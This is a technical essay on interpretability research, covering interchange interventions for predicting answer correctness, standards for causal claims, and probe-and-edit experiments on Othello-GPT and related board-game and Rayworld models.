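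Interchange interventions build on causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one. A researcher first writes down a simple model with a few variables, such as two lamps and a rule that outputs "lit" if either is on. The researcher then looks for each variable in the network and tests the match by, for example, taking the right-lamp part of the activations from a run on one input and inserting it into a run on another. If the match is correct, the network should give the same answer as the rule for the new combination of lamps.

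A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which its output matches the high-level model's. Huang and colleagues find the right part of the activations with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a subspace by gradient descent until swaps have the predicted effects. Makelov and colleagues had shown that this search can find illusory directions, but this is less of a risk in the residual stream, where Huang and colleagues take all their features.

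Most of their experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. For a new question, they take the activations that should hold an intermediate variable and insert them into runs on questions the model has already answered correctly. If the outputs follow the high-level model, they predict that the answer to the new question is also correct. They call this method counterfactual simulation and compare it with baselines including the model's own confidence and an ordinary probe they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones.

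On familiar price questions, the ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.955 and the simulation had an AUC of 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency format, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, while the simulation's fell only to 0.856. The table gives AUCs for this change and three others. Its third column shows results for the same kind of probe, applied where interventions had located a causal variable.

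| Change to the input | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Probe on causal variables | Model's confidence, best version | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency format in price questions | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Language of the names in the naming task | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Distracting text in multiple-choice exams | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
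| Rewording of an instruction-following task | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first for eight of the ten changes tested. The comparison between the two probes is more useful here because they differ only in location. Probing at a causal location helped a lot with names and somewhat with prices, but made almost no difference in the other two tasks. Some of counterfactual simulation's advantage must therefore come from the method itself, which tests whether the features still produce the right effects.

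The benefit depends on knowing the mechanism. For exams that range from law to algebra, the only high-level model available describes the choice between lettered options, and on familiar questions the simulation predicted correctness no better than the network's own confidence did. Each prediction also takes many extra runs. Some features in early layers passed the interchange test but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them properly even when it later makes a mistake.

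### Stating the interventions behind a claim

Phrases such as "the network represents the lamp" can refer to any of these kinds of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state three things with every claim. The *estimand* is the exact quantity they are trying to measure, such as how often the answer changes after an edit. The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations that the claim covers. The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can find the difference by looking at the filings or weighing them without also using a magnet.

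Joshi and colleagues rank evidence by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. A probe provides evidence of association, on the lowest rung. An edit that changes the average output over many inputs provides evidence on the second. The third rung is for counterfactual claims about what would have happened in one particular case, and Joshi and colleagues include the claim that a component was necessary for an answer. Evidence on one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Patching can thus show that changing some part of a network is sufficient to change the answer, but changing other parts might have the same effect, and the network might have produced the same answer without the patched part.

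In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. This figure depends on how one reads the verbs. They count "encodes" as potentially a counterfactual claim, while many researchers use it to mean only that a probe succeeded. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the gaps to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

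Neel Nanda and others have argued for a more pragmatic standard, which judges a method by whether it succeeds on well-chosen test tasks that stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success supports conclusions about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test task but fail at the goal. Their example is probes that score well but fail on new kinds of input. In the lamp example, an experimenter who had swapped activations only between terse logs could claim that the swaps change the answer as the lamp rule predicts in such logs, but would need to test swaps in stories too before making a claim about stories.

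## Reading and editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Board games suit these tests because a short program can work out the true state after every move. The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on nothing but lists of Othello moves, named it Othello-GPT, and looked for the board in its activations. (The group included Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who later wrote the definition of a world model with the maps g and φ₁.)

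Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board with lettered rows and numbered columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, White with discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A new disc must go on an empty square and must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The line can run along a row, a column or a diagonal. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

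Suppose Black opens at E3. This traps the white disc on E4 between E3 and E5 and turns it black. White replies at D3, which traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. It is easy to tell from the list "E3, D3" that the occupied squares are these two and the four in the centre. But the list never mentions D4, so a reader has to apply the rules to find out that its disc changed from black to white.

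### Training on lists of moves

Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The vectors for the 60 tokens start out random, so nothing in the network's design indicates that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The random games contain no strategy, so the best possible prediction is to give every legal move the same probability.

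They then checked whether the network's most probable next move was legal, and trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives error rates in per cent, using the best layer for each probe.

| Network | Illegal moves | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
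| Trained on random games | 0.01 | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Memorising games can't explain the 0.01 per cent error rate. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million random games, none of which opened at C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Some boards from the excluded games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves as input.

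### Why "mine" and "yours" worked where "black" and "white" did not

The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4 per cent of squares, only slightly better than a probe that could tell which squares were occupied but guessed their colours at random. About 47 per cent of squares are occupied on average, so that probe would be wrong on about 23.5 per cent. A weighted sum of the moves already gives occupancy, so under the 2025 definition only the colours could count as learned, and the linear probes recovered little information about colour.

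The probe with a hidden layer found the colours, but, as with the Karel robot, the activations might have held only a list of moves from which the probe computed the board. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was unimpressed by the result at first for this reason. The same kind of probe did badly on an untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves, and this partly answers the objection. But a trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier to decode, still without computing the board.

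Earlier linear probes had failed to recover the board because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda reported in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that linear probes could recover it, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) worked out the result in full in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. This raised the share of squares their linear probes classified correctly from at most 75.0 per cent with colour labels to 99.6 per cent. As a baseline, choosing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game is correct for 61.8 per cent of squares.

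The change matters because a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m and p have the same sign, which a probe with a hidden layer can detect but a weighted sum of the two can't. If the activations contain m and p, one would expect a linear probe to fail on colour and a slightly larger one to succeed, which is what Li and colleagues found.

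The new labels also fit the game better. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) reached the same result in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They point out that the rule for a legal move needs only the distinction between one's own discs and the opponent's, so a network that uses this distinction can apply one rule on every turn. Both groups found attention heads that attend only to every second move, so some heads collect one player's moves and others collect the other player's.

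A linear probe is too simple to work out from a list of moves which discs have changed colour, so this result largely answers Mitchell's objection. It made her rethink her position, and it impressed her even more after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. The result is also a reason to be cautious about failed probes. For some months the evidence suggested that the board had no simple form inside the network, because researchers had probed for black and white discs.

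### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board by changing a single square in its activations. They held the trained probe fixed and moved the activation vector x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's error measured against the board they wanted and α is the size of the step. After enough steps, the probe gives the altered board.

One such edit is not enough, because later layers still bring in unedited information from earlier moves. In one example from Li and colleagues, the disc was back to its old colour one layer after the edit. They therefore edited the vector at the last move, let one layer run, edited again, and continued to the end of the network. Editing the last five layers worked best. Starting much earlier meant editing layers that did not yet represent the board reliably, and starting much later left too little computation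 for the predictions to change.

Nanda and colleagues replaced all this with an addition. Their linear probe provides a vector v for "this square is mine", another for "yours" and another for "empty", and the edit in each layer is just

x′ = x + αv.

The game "E3, D3" can serve as an example. It is Black's turn, and this is the part of the board that matters, with the legal moves marked:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
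|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | legal | legal | legal | legal | legal |
| **D** | | white | white | white | |
| **E** | | black | black | black | |

Now change D4 from white to black, which for the player about to move means from "yours" to "mine". The rules of Othello give a different set of legal moves:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | legal | legal | | legal | legal |
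| **D** | legal | white | black | white | legal |
| **E** | | black | black | black | |

C4 was legal only because it trapped D4 against E4, so it is no longer legal. D2 becomes legal because it traps D3 against the new black disc on D4, and D6 becomes legal because it traps D5. The other four moves remain legal. C3, for instance, no longer traps D4 but still traps D3 against E3.

The edited board has six legal moves, so the test takes the network's top six predictions. The error count is the number of illegal moves among them plus the number of legal moves missing from them. A network that follows the edit perfectly makes no errors. If the edit had no effect, the top six would be C2 to C6 and one more square. C4 and the extra square would be illegal, and D2 and D6 would be missing, for a total of four errors. If the extra square happened to be D2 or D6, there would be two errors.

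Both groups used 1,000 test cases for each kind of edit. Nanda and colleagues report these average numbers of errors:

| Edit | No edit | Gradient steps | Adding one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Under this scoring, each wrong move counts twice, once for itself and once for the legal move it displaced. An average of 0.10 therefore means that at most five edits in a hundred led to any mistake.

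Li and colleagues also made 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach, including the one in the example. Black's opening move leaves White with a single disc, and White's reply adds one and turns at least one more, so White must then have at least three discs. On the edited board White has two. The predictions for such boards averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without an edit. A network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which sequences would have no basis for predicting moves on these boards, but the predictions matched the rules of Othello about as well as they did on possible boards.

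These edits seem unlikely to work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, a risk that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated. The edits are to the residual stream, where that risk is smaller, and the vectors come from a probe trained to decode the board, not from a search for whatever changes the output. The effects are also specific. An edit to D4 has to remove one move, add two and leave four alone, and an accidental pathway would have to produce the correct changes for squares all over the board. Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from penalising changes to the other 63 squares, which suggests that the edits were already fairly selective.

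The same method can show which squares matter for a prediction. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were nearly always those that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if the network had learned something about good play.

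Nanda and colleagues could also decode and edit whether the last move had turned a given disc. Subtracting the vector for "just turned" reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. This effect is large, but weaker than that of editing the disc's owner directly.

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support the claim that large language models build world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) interprets the edits more narrowly, as evidence that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board that plays a role in its predictions. The narrower interpretation is better because the experiments did not involve networks trained on ordinary text, and they tested whether the network represents the current state of the board, not whether it can imagine games.

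### Boards that are decodable but have no effect

Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks with between one and eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted a legal move about 95 per cent of the time. Probes could also recover most of the board from it. First-layer probes were about equally accurate in networks of every depth, and in the eight-layer network they classified 90.8 per cent of squares correctly.

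Their edits changed more than one disc. They took a game and two legal next moves, A and B, ran the network on the game followed by B, and altered the activations until the probe's output matched the board that A would have produced. If the network uses the board, its scores for the following move should then resemble those it produces after A. In the one-layer networks, the edit made no real difference. In a network with four layers and a single attention head, it worked about as well as in the full-sized one.

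The one-layer networks are thus a real example of the network with idle lamp states. A plausible reason the board has no effect in them is that it appears only after their single layer, when all the network can still do is take one weighted sum of its activations for each possible move. A move is legal if any one of several lines has the right combination of squares, and a weighted sum can capture this only roughly.

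Something similar happens at the end of the eight-layer network. Probes are close to their most accurate in the last two layers, but edits there had no effect, while edits in the middle layers worked, mostly in the earlier part of the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network no longer uses the board state by that point in the network. So a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate which layer to edit, let alone whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. The editing method is unlikely to be at fault, since it worked in other layers and other networks, but a bad edit remains a possible cause of the null result, and these averages come from only 50 games.

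In the widest replication so far, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Every model trained on all of the random games predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With only 20,000 random games, the versions not pretrained on text were wrong 24 to 38 per cent of the time. Pretraining on text mostly made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the versions without this pretraining failed in 3 to 6 per cent of cases, even with all the data.

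Yuan and Søgaard learned a mapping from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how similar the two sets of activations were after mapping. The similarities ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, which Yuan and Søgaard consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

That seems too strong. They measured the similarities on models trained on only 20,000 games, and these models still made many illegal predictions on random games. All the models also saw the same moves, which could explain why their activations were similar, and the study didn't include untrained models for comparison. Most importantly, they did not edit any activations. Their study does show that more than one architecture can learn to play legally, but it doesn't establish whether all seven kinds of model use a representation of the board to do so.

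### The bag of heuristics

A different objection is compatible with the edits working and concerns how the network computes the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined individual neurons, the units of the small network inside each layer. One neuron in the second layer follows a rule that applies only to four particular neighbouring squares. If the last move was at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". This is often right, because a move at A4 may well have captured those discs. It is wrong if B4 or C4 already belonged to the player about to move and was not captured, and later layers then have to correct the error.

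Lin and colleagues conjecture that the network computes the whole board using many such rules rather than one compact algorithm, though they could not rule out that it also has one. They also found rules on the output side. For about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, a neuron in the fifth to seventh layers almost perfectly detects the pattern or a small group of patterns for the same move.

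Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions such as "is D3 yours?", to predict how active the neuron would be. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. When they replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but removing the neurons sharply reduced its performance.

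They also tested single patterns. A move can be legal because of a diagonal line or a line along a row, so they switched off the neurons for one line and compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where only the other line did. For 48 squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of the first group and 7.9 per cent of the second. The neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the first group. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has further mechanisms that the trees miss.

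Mitchell sees the heuristics as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has a world model. She thinks a world model should be abstract and efficient as well as causal, and compares Othello-GPT to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding epicycles. A collection of rules about particular squares would not help on a 10-by-10 board.

The reply is that a network of this kind may use local rules to compute a board and read it. The neurons that detect legal moves are an example. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of discs, so a network that has to check every square at once needs a separate check for each line. A reader's comment on the post by Lin and colleagues compares this to an ordinary program for finding legal moves. While the program runs, the processor only performs a long series of local checks, and if they all ran in parallel, nobody would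 see the algorithm behind them. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate all the checks.

The transformer architecture is why Othello-GPT computes the board with fallible rules. Lin and colleagues note that a person can update the board one move at a time, but a transformer can't. Another commenter explains that after a late layer completes the board for one move, the early layers that process the next move can't access it. The network has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it has to estimate each board afresh from the moves and from partly computed earlier boards. Rules that are usually right, with later corrections, are a reasonable way to do that.

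I would separate two claims here that both go under the name of heuristics.

One claim is that the network uses shortcuts to go from moves to predictions, without representing the board. The other is that some local rules compute the board state and others use it to make predictions. The edits are strong evidence against the first claim and are compatible with the second. The 2025 definition is also compatible with the second claim, because it does not specify how the activations must come to encode the board.

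Othello-GPT may also use shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the board first became fully decodable with the layer where the top predictions first became correct. From about the thirtieth move on, the predictions sometimes became correct in an earlier layer, and this happened more often as the board filled up. It also happened when only the squares that made each move legal had to be decodable. Simpler cues may be enough at this stage, because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. Yet edits to the board representation still worked, with 0.112 errors on average against 1.988 without an edit, so the network probably uses both the board and shortcuts.

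### Evidence that could settle the question

A direct test would be to edit D4 in the example and measure the neurons that detect legal moves. If these neurons use the model's internal board, those for the line from D2 to D4 should become active and those for the line from C4 to E4 should become inactive. If they respond to the moves themselves, their activity should not change. Singh and colleagues found that their trees worked about as well with a probe's readings as with the true board. This fits the idea that the neurons use the internal board, but the readings and the true board are nearly identical on ordinary games, so only an edit can tell them apart.

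Whether the many rules have something in common is a separate matter, and here the evidence is more recent. An ordinary linear probe for the board consists of 192 unrelated vectors, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to share its parts. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a map that turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for square s in state c is

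score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c.

This probe uses 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It classified 99 per cent of squares correctly with 58 per cent as many parameters as the linear probe. The linear probe, compressed to the same size by a standard method, classified only 85 per cent correctly.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, although nobody gave the probe that layout. About 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54 per cent of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. The figure was 24 per cent for a probe trained on artificial activations that encoded the same boards with random vectors, so some of the geometry comes from the boards themselves, but not all of it.

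Edits with this probe left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. But they searched for the best edit strength separately for each test position, which makes low error counts easier to reach. They also explicitly avoid claiming that the network itself uses separate square and state vectors. The result makes it less likely that the network relies on a set of wholly unrelated rules, but it describes how the network represents the board, not the rules that compute that representation. *MetaOthello* (2026) tests more directly how general those rules are by training the same kind of network on versions of Othello with altered rules.

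Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's mistakes could provide further evidence. Suppose a local rule misfires, the probe shows a disc in the wrong colour, and the network predicts a move that would be legal on that mistaken board. If correcting the disc in the network's board representation also corrected the prediction, this would meet Harding's criterion of misrepresentation and show that the rules affect predictions through that representation.

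The figure of 0.01 per cent understates how often such mistakes occur, because it covers only the network's top choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. Of these games, 115 contained at least one illegal move, which works out at roughly one illegal move in 500.

Cao and colleagues sorted illegal moves into three classes: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. They substituted such moves into real games and trained linear probes on the activations that followed. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94. They also classified moves as legal or as one of the three illegal classes with 77.6 per cent accuracy.

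They also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next and looks for a change in these distances around a given turn. Its AUC was about 0.68, and about 0.75 when they first used a sparse autoencoder to translate the activations into a large set of learned features.

The network was trained only on legal games, so it never had to recognise a violation and may not use this information. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim and leave edits to future work. They also did not check whether the illegal moves in the 115 games would have been legal on a misread board, the comparison that would be most useful in the dispute over heuristics.

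## Board-game models under changed rules, notation and positions

The Othello-GPT experiments used networks that had learned one game in one notation. They do not show whether a board representation persists when the rules or notation change, or whether networks trained on other games form one at all. Two groups have since varied the game. Others have used chess, where it is easy to compare familiar positions with very strange ones.

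### One network trained on two games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato define a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. Changing these rules produces variants of Othello whose transcripts look much like those of ordinary Othello.

| Game | Legal moves | Trapped discs | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | must trap a line of discs | all change colour | standard |
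| NoMidFlip | as in Classic | only the two at the ends of the line change colour | standard |
| DelFlank | any empty square next to one's own disc | leave the board | standard |
| Iago | as in Classic | as in Classic | scrambled |

Researchers trained networks of the same size as Othello-GPT, some on 20 million transcripts of one game and others on 40 million transcripts split evenly between two games. The transcripts were not labeled by game. To compare games with different numbers of legal moves, the researchers scored predictions on a scale where 0 is uniform guessing and 1 is the best possible score. Every network scored above 0.98.

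The same moves can produce different boards in two games. If a move traps three black discs, all three turn white in Classic, but the middle one stays black in NoMidFlip. A network trained on both games might represent the two boards in separate directions of its activations or in the same directions.

Chawla and colleagues trained one linear probe on Classic games and another on games of the variant, both using activations from the same mixed network. They then edited the network's representation of boards in the variant by adding vectors from the Classic probe in all eight layers. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the variant's own probe. This is expected for NoMidFlip, because the corresponding vectors of the two probes have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). For DelFlank the similarity was only about 0.67,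 yet the edits still transferred.

This is a demanding kind of probe transfer, since the transferred vectors changed the network's predictions as well as decoding its activations. But the network had trained on both games, so the result doesn't show that a board representation would carry over to rules it hadn't trained on. Chawla and colleagues also trained each network only once.

The network must still make different predictions where the games differ. In the network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip, this depends largely on a short path through the fourth and fifth layers, which marks the squares on which the games differ and carries information about which game is more likely. Chawla and colleagues took openings legal in both games and measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one. Moves legal only in Classic received 0.48 of that probability. Editing the path toward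 Classic raised this share to 0.68, and editing it toward NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. The same kind of edit to another attention head in the fifth layer had no effect.

With DelFlank, the network keeps track of only one of the boards. Random DelFlank games soon include a move that Classic forbids, so a transcript still legal in both games after a dozen moves almost certainly comes from Classic. On such transcripts, the Classic probe was about 99 per cent accurate in the fifth layer, and the DelFlank probe only about 67 per cent. The moves still determine the DelFlank board exactly, but a network trained on random games would hardly ever need that board on these transcripts. In Li and colleagues' terms, the DelFlank world model is local even within DelFlank.

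### A scrambled notation and the rotation that undoes it

Iago uses the rules of Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square, so the token for D3 in Classic might mean G7 in Iago. Every Classic game has an Iago counterpart with the same boards, so comparing the two tests invariance to notation alone.

The probes for the two notations look unrelated. The cosine similarity between matching vectors averages 0.03, the same as for random vectors, so a Classic probe should fail on Iago games if nobody adjusts it. Chawla and colleagues then checked whether one probe turns into the other after a rotation. A probe has 192 vectors, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states, and each vector has 512 numbers. Write the Classic vectors as the rows of a matrix W_C and the Iago vectors as the rows of W_I. The task is to find the matrix R that minimises

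‖W_C R − W_I‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

The condition on R means that it can rotate or reflect the whole space but can't change lengths or angles. With the best such R in each layer, the average similarity was 0.98.

The similarity of 0.98 has to be judged against a baseline, because fitting a rotation guarantees some agreement. A rotation can align any single vector with any other, and in 512 dimensions it has 130,816 adjustable numbers, more than the 98,304 weights in the probe itself. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the rotation on the same vectors that they then compared. With shuffled probes, the similarity still reached 0.68. A rotation can't change the 18,336 angles between pairs of vectors within a probe, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.98 is evidence that these angles largely match between Classic and Iago. For example, if the vectors for "D3 is mine" and "D4 is mine" point in similar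 directions in Classic, they should also do so in Iago, although different tokens stand for those squares.

A second experiment avoids fitting and testing on the same vectors. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to matched activations from the two notations, using all layers and positions together. They then ran new games in Classic notation, rotated the activations after one layer and ran the remaining layers on the result. The network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, compared with a score of −2.9 without the rotation. This worked after each of the first seven layers. After the eighth it worked only early in the game, probably because there were no later layers to continue the computation in the new notation.

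This is not invariance in the strict sense, which requires the same probe to work in both notations, because here the probe needs a correction first. Fitting the correction requires matched examples, so researchers must already know which Iago moves correspond to which Classic ones. They could not use it on undeciphered Iago transcripts.

If Othello-GPT were trained twice from different random weights, "D3 is mine" would presumably point in a different direction each time, but that would not show that the two networks represent different things. Within one network, the directions matter because later layers respond to particular ones. A neuron tuned only to the Classic direction for "D3 is mine" gets almost no signal from the Iago direction. The network may have neurons that respond to both directions, or two sets of neurons that ended up with the same layout because they solve the same problem.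 Rotated activations would lead to correct Iago moves in either case.

*MetaOthello* describes the representations as largely syntax-invariant, which fits the arrangement of the board but not the directions that encode it. A further test would be to switch off neurons that detect legal moves in Classic and check whether the model also predicts the matching moves in Iago less accurately.

### Simpler rules make the board harder to edit

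Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, kept the network and its training almost entirely fixed and varied the world that produced the data. They wanted to know which worlds lead to a network whose state a researcher can set. Their measure of decoding is

Probe Skill = 1 − L_probe / L_trivial,

where L_probe is the probe's error on new data and L_trivial is the error of a guess that ignores the network, such as the most common state of each square.

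For editing, they compare the network's prediction after the edit with two correct answers, one for the edited world and one for the original world. Call the distances to these d_edit and d_orig, counting only the moves whose legality the edit changes. Then

Edit Index = (d_orig − d_edit) / (d_orig + d_edit).

The index runs from −1, when the prediction still matches the original world, to +1, when it matches the edited one. A prediction at a distance of 0.3 from the original answer and 0.1 from the edited one scores +0.5. A second measure, Edit Fidelity, covers the whole output. It is 0 if the edit brings the prediction no closer to the edited world overall and 1 if the match is perfect. Brodjian and colleagues call an editing method successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

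They edited the activations in three ways. The first makes the smallest change that causes a linear probe to output the new state. The second changes the activations by gradient descent through a nonlinear probe, as Li and colleagues did. The third uses an inverse map, a small network trained to predict the activations from the true state, and replaces the whole activation vector in one layer with the network's output.

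The table shows Probe Skill for linear probes on the raw list of moves and on the network, and the Edit Index for each method. "Adjacent" means a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour.

| Rules | Probe on moves | Probe on network | Linear-probe edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, discs flip | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
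| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Under simpler rules, the board remains easy to decode, but the edits stop working. The failure in the last row is the least informative because each square in that game only ever receives one colour. A disc's position therefore determines its colour, and the training data provide no evidence of what should follow if a disc had the other colour.

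The row above it is more puzzling because legal moves there do depend on colour. A plausible explanation is that the network can find legal moves without assembling a board. If discs never flip, each belongs to whoever placed it, and the legal squares are the empty neighbours of one's own earlier moves. Attention could collect these directly from the transcript. This explanation fits the rise in the inverse map's index to +0.40 when Brodjian and colleagues wrote the edit both at the current move and at the point in the transcript where the disc was placed. Probes also do equally well on the raw moves and on the network, so the board isn't a learned world model by Li and colleagues' definition either.

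The board in this game can be set in some positions. An inverse map fitted only to positions after 20 moves reached +0.86 at that point in the game. It also worked a few moves earlier or later when the same player was to move, but it failed whenever it was the other player's turn.

The second row doesn't contradict *MetaOthello*, even though DelFlank also allows adjacent placement and the Classic probe could still edit its boards. The studies differ in where they edit, how they score the result and what happens to trapped discs. The DelFlank network had also trained on Classic, a game that is hard to model without representing the board. Perhaps training on a game that requires the board also makes the board editable in another game.

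### An edit that works without a representation of position

Brodjian and colleagues built a second world, Rayworld, in which two discs drift across a flat area at constant speed. An observer sees them only as a line of 128 pixels, with a brighter or dimmer stretch wherever a disc is in view. A network with the same design as the Othello networks predicts the next line from the earlier lines. The true state is eight numbers that give the position and velocity of each disc. An edit moves one disc elsewhere.

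A linear probe decodes the state with an R² of 0.872. After the linear-probe edit, the probe can give the new position exactly, but the predicted picture barely changes, with an Edit Index of −0.10. Gradient steps do no better, with an index of −0.16. The inverse map succeeds, with an index of +0.59 and a fidelity of 0.66. Averaging the activations of the ten nearest training states reaches only +0.33, so the inverse map's success isn't simply recall of similar examples.

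Although one method can set the position of a disc and two others can't, the network probably doesn't have a world model of positions in the sense of a representation that it uses. When the researchers passed each layer's activations directly to the output layer, a rough version of the next picture appeared after the third layer and most of it after the fifth, which is also roughly where the inverse map begins to work well. The map therefore seems to write a partly finished picture of the next frame, which later layers refine.

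Decodability doesn't help here either. A nonlinear probe does almost as well on an untrained network (0.945) as on the trained one (0.973), because the pictures already reveal most of the state. An inverse map replaces a whole vector, so a successful intervention with it is weak evidence that the network uses any one property encoded there. Brodjian and colleagues draw the same distinction between controlling a network with a simulator's state and showing that the network has such a state. The former may be enough for someone who only wants control.

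### Causal states and what prediction requires

To explain these results, Brodjian and colleagues turn to computational mechanics, a branch of mathematics that studies how much of the past one needs in order to predict the future. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. In symbols, histories x and x′ are equivalent if

P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u,

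where u stands for later inputs that come from outside and need no predicting. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that loses nothing for prediction. A perfect predictor has to keep causal states apart and can ignore any finer differences.

In the room with two lamps, u is the series of later switch presses, and the network has to predict "lit" or "dark". Suppose the log can end at any time, and some switches may have stopped working.

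| Switches that still work | Lamp states with the same future | Number of causal states |
|---|---|---|
| neither | both off; at least one on | 2 |
| left only | both off; only left on; right on, whatever the left lamp does | 3 |
| both | each of the four lamp states separately | 4 |

If only the left switch works and the right lamp is on, the answer will always be "lit", so a good predictor can ignore the left lamp. If both switches work, every difference between the lamps can affect later answers. The room is the same in all three rows, but how much of it a predictor has to track depends on the number of possible futures.

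This suggests that training a network for more possible futures could make its state more like the world's. Brodjian and colleagues changed Rayworld so that every picture came from a different viewpoint. The network received the next viewpoint only after it had processed the current picture, and it had to draw the next picture from the activations at that single step. In a version with eight pixels, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for linear-probe edits and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient edits. With 128 pixels it rose less, to +0.20 and +0.14, which falls short of success.

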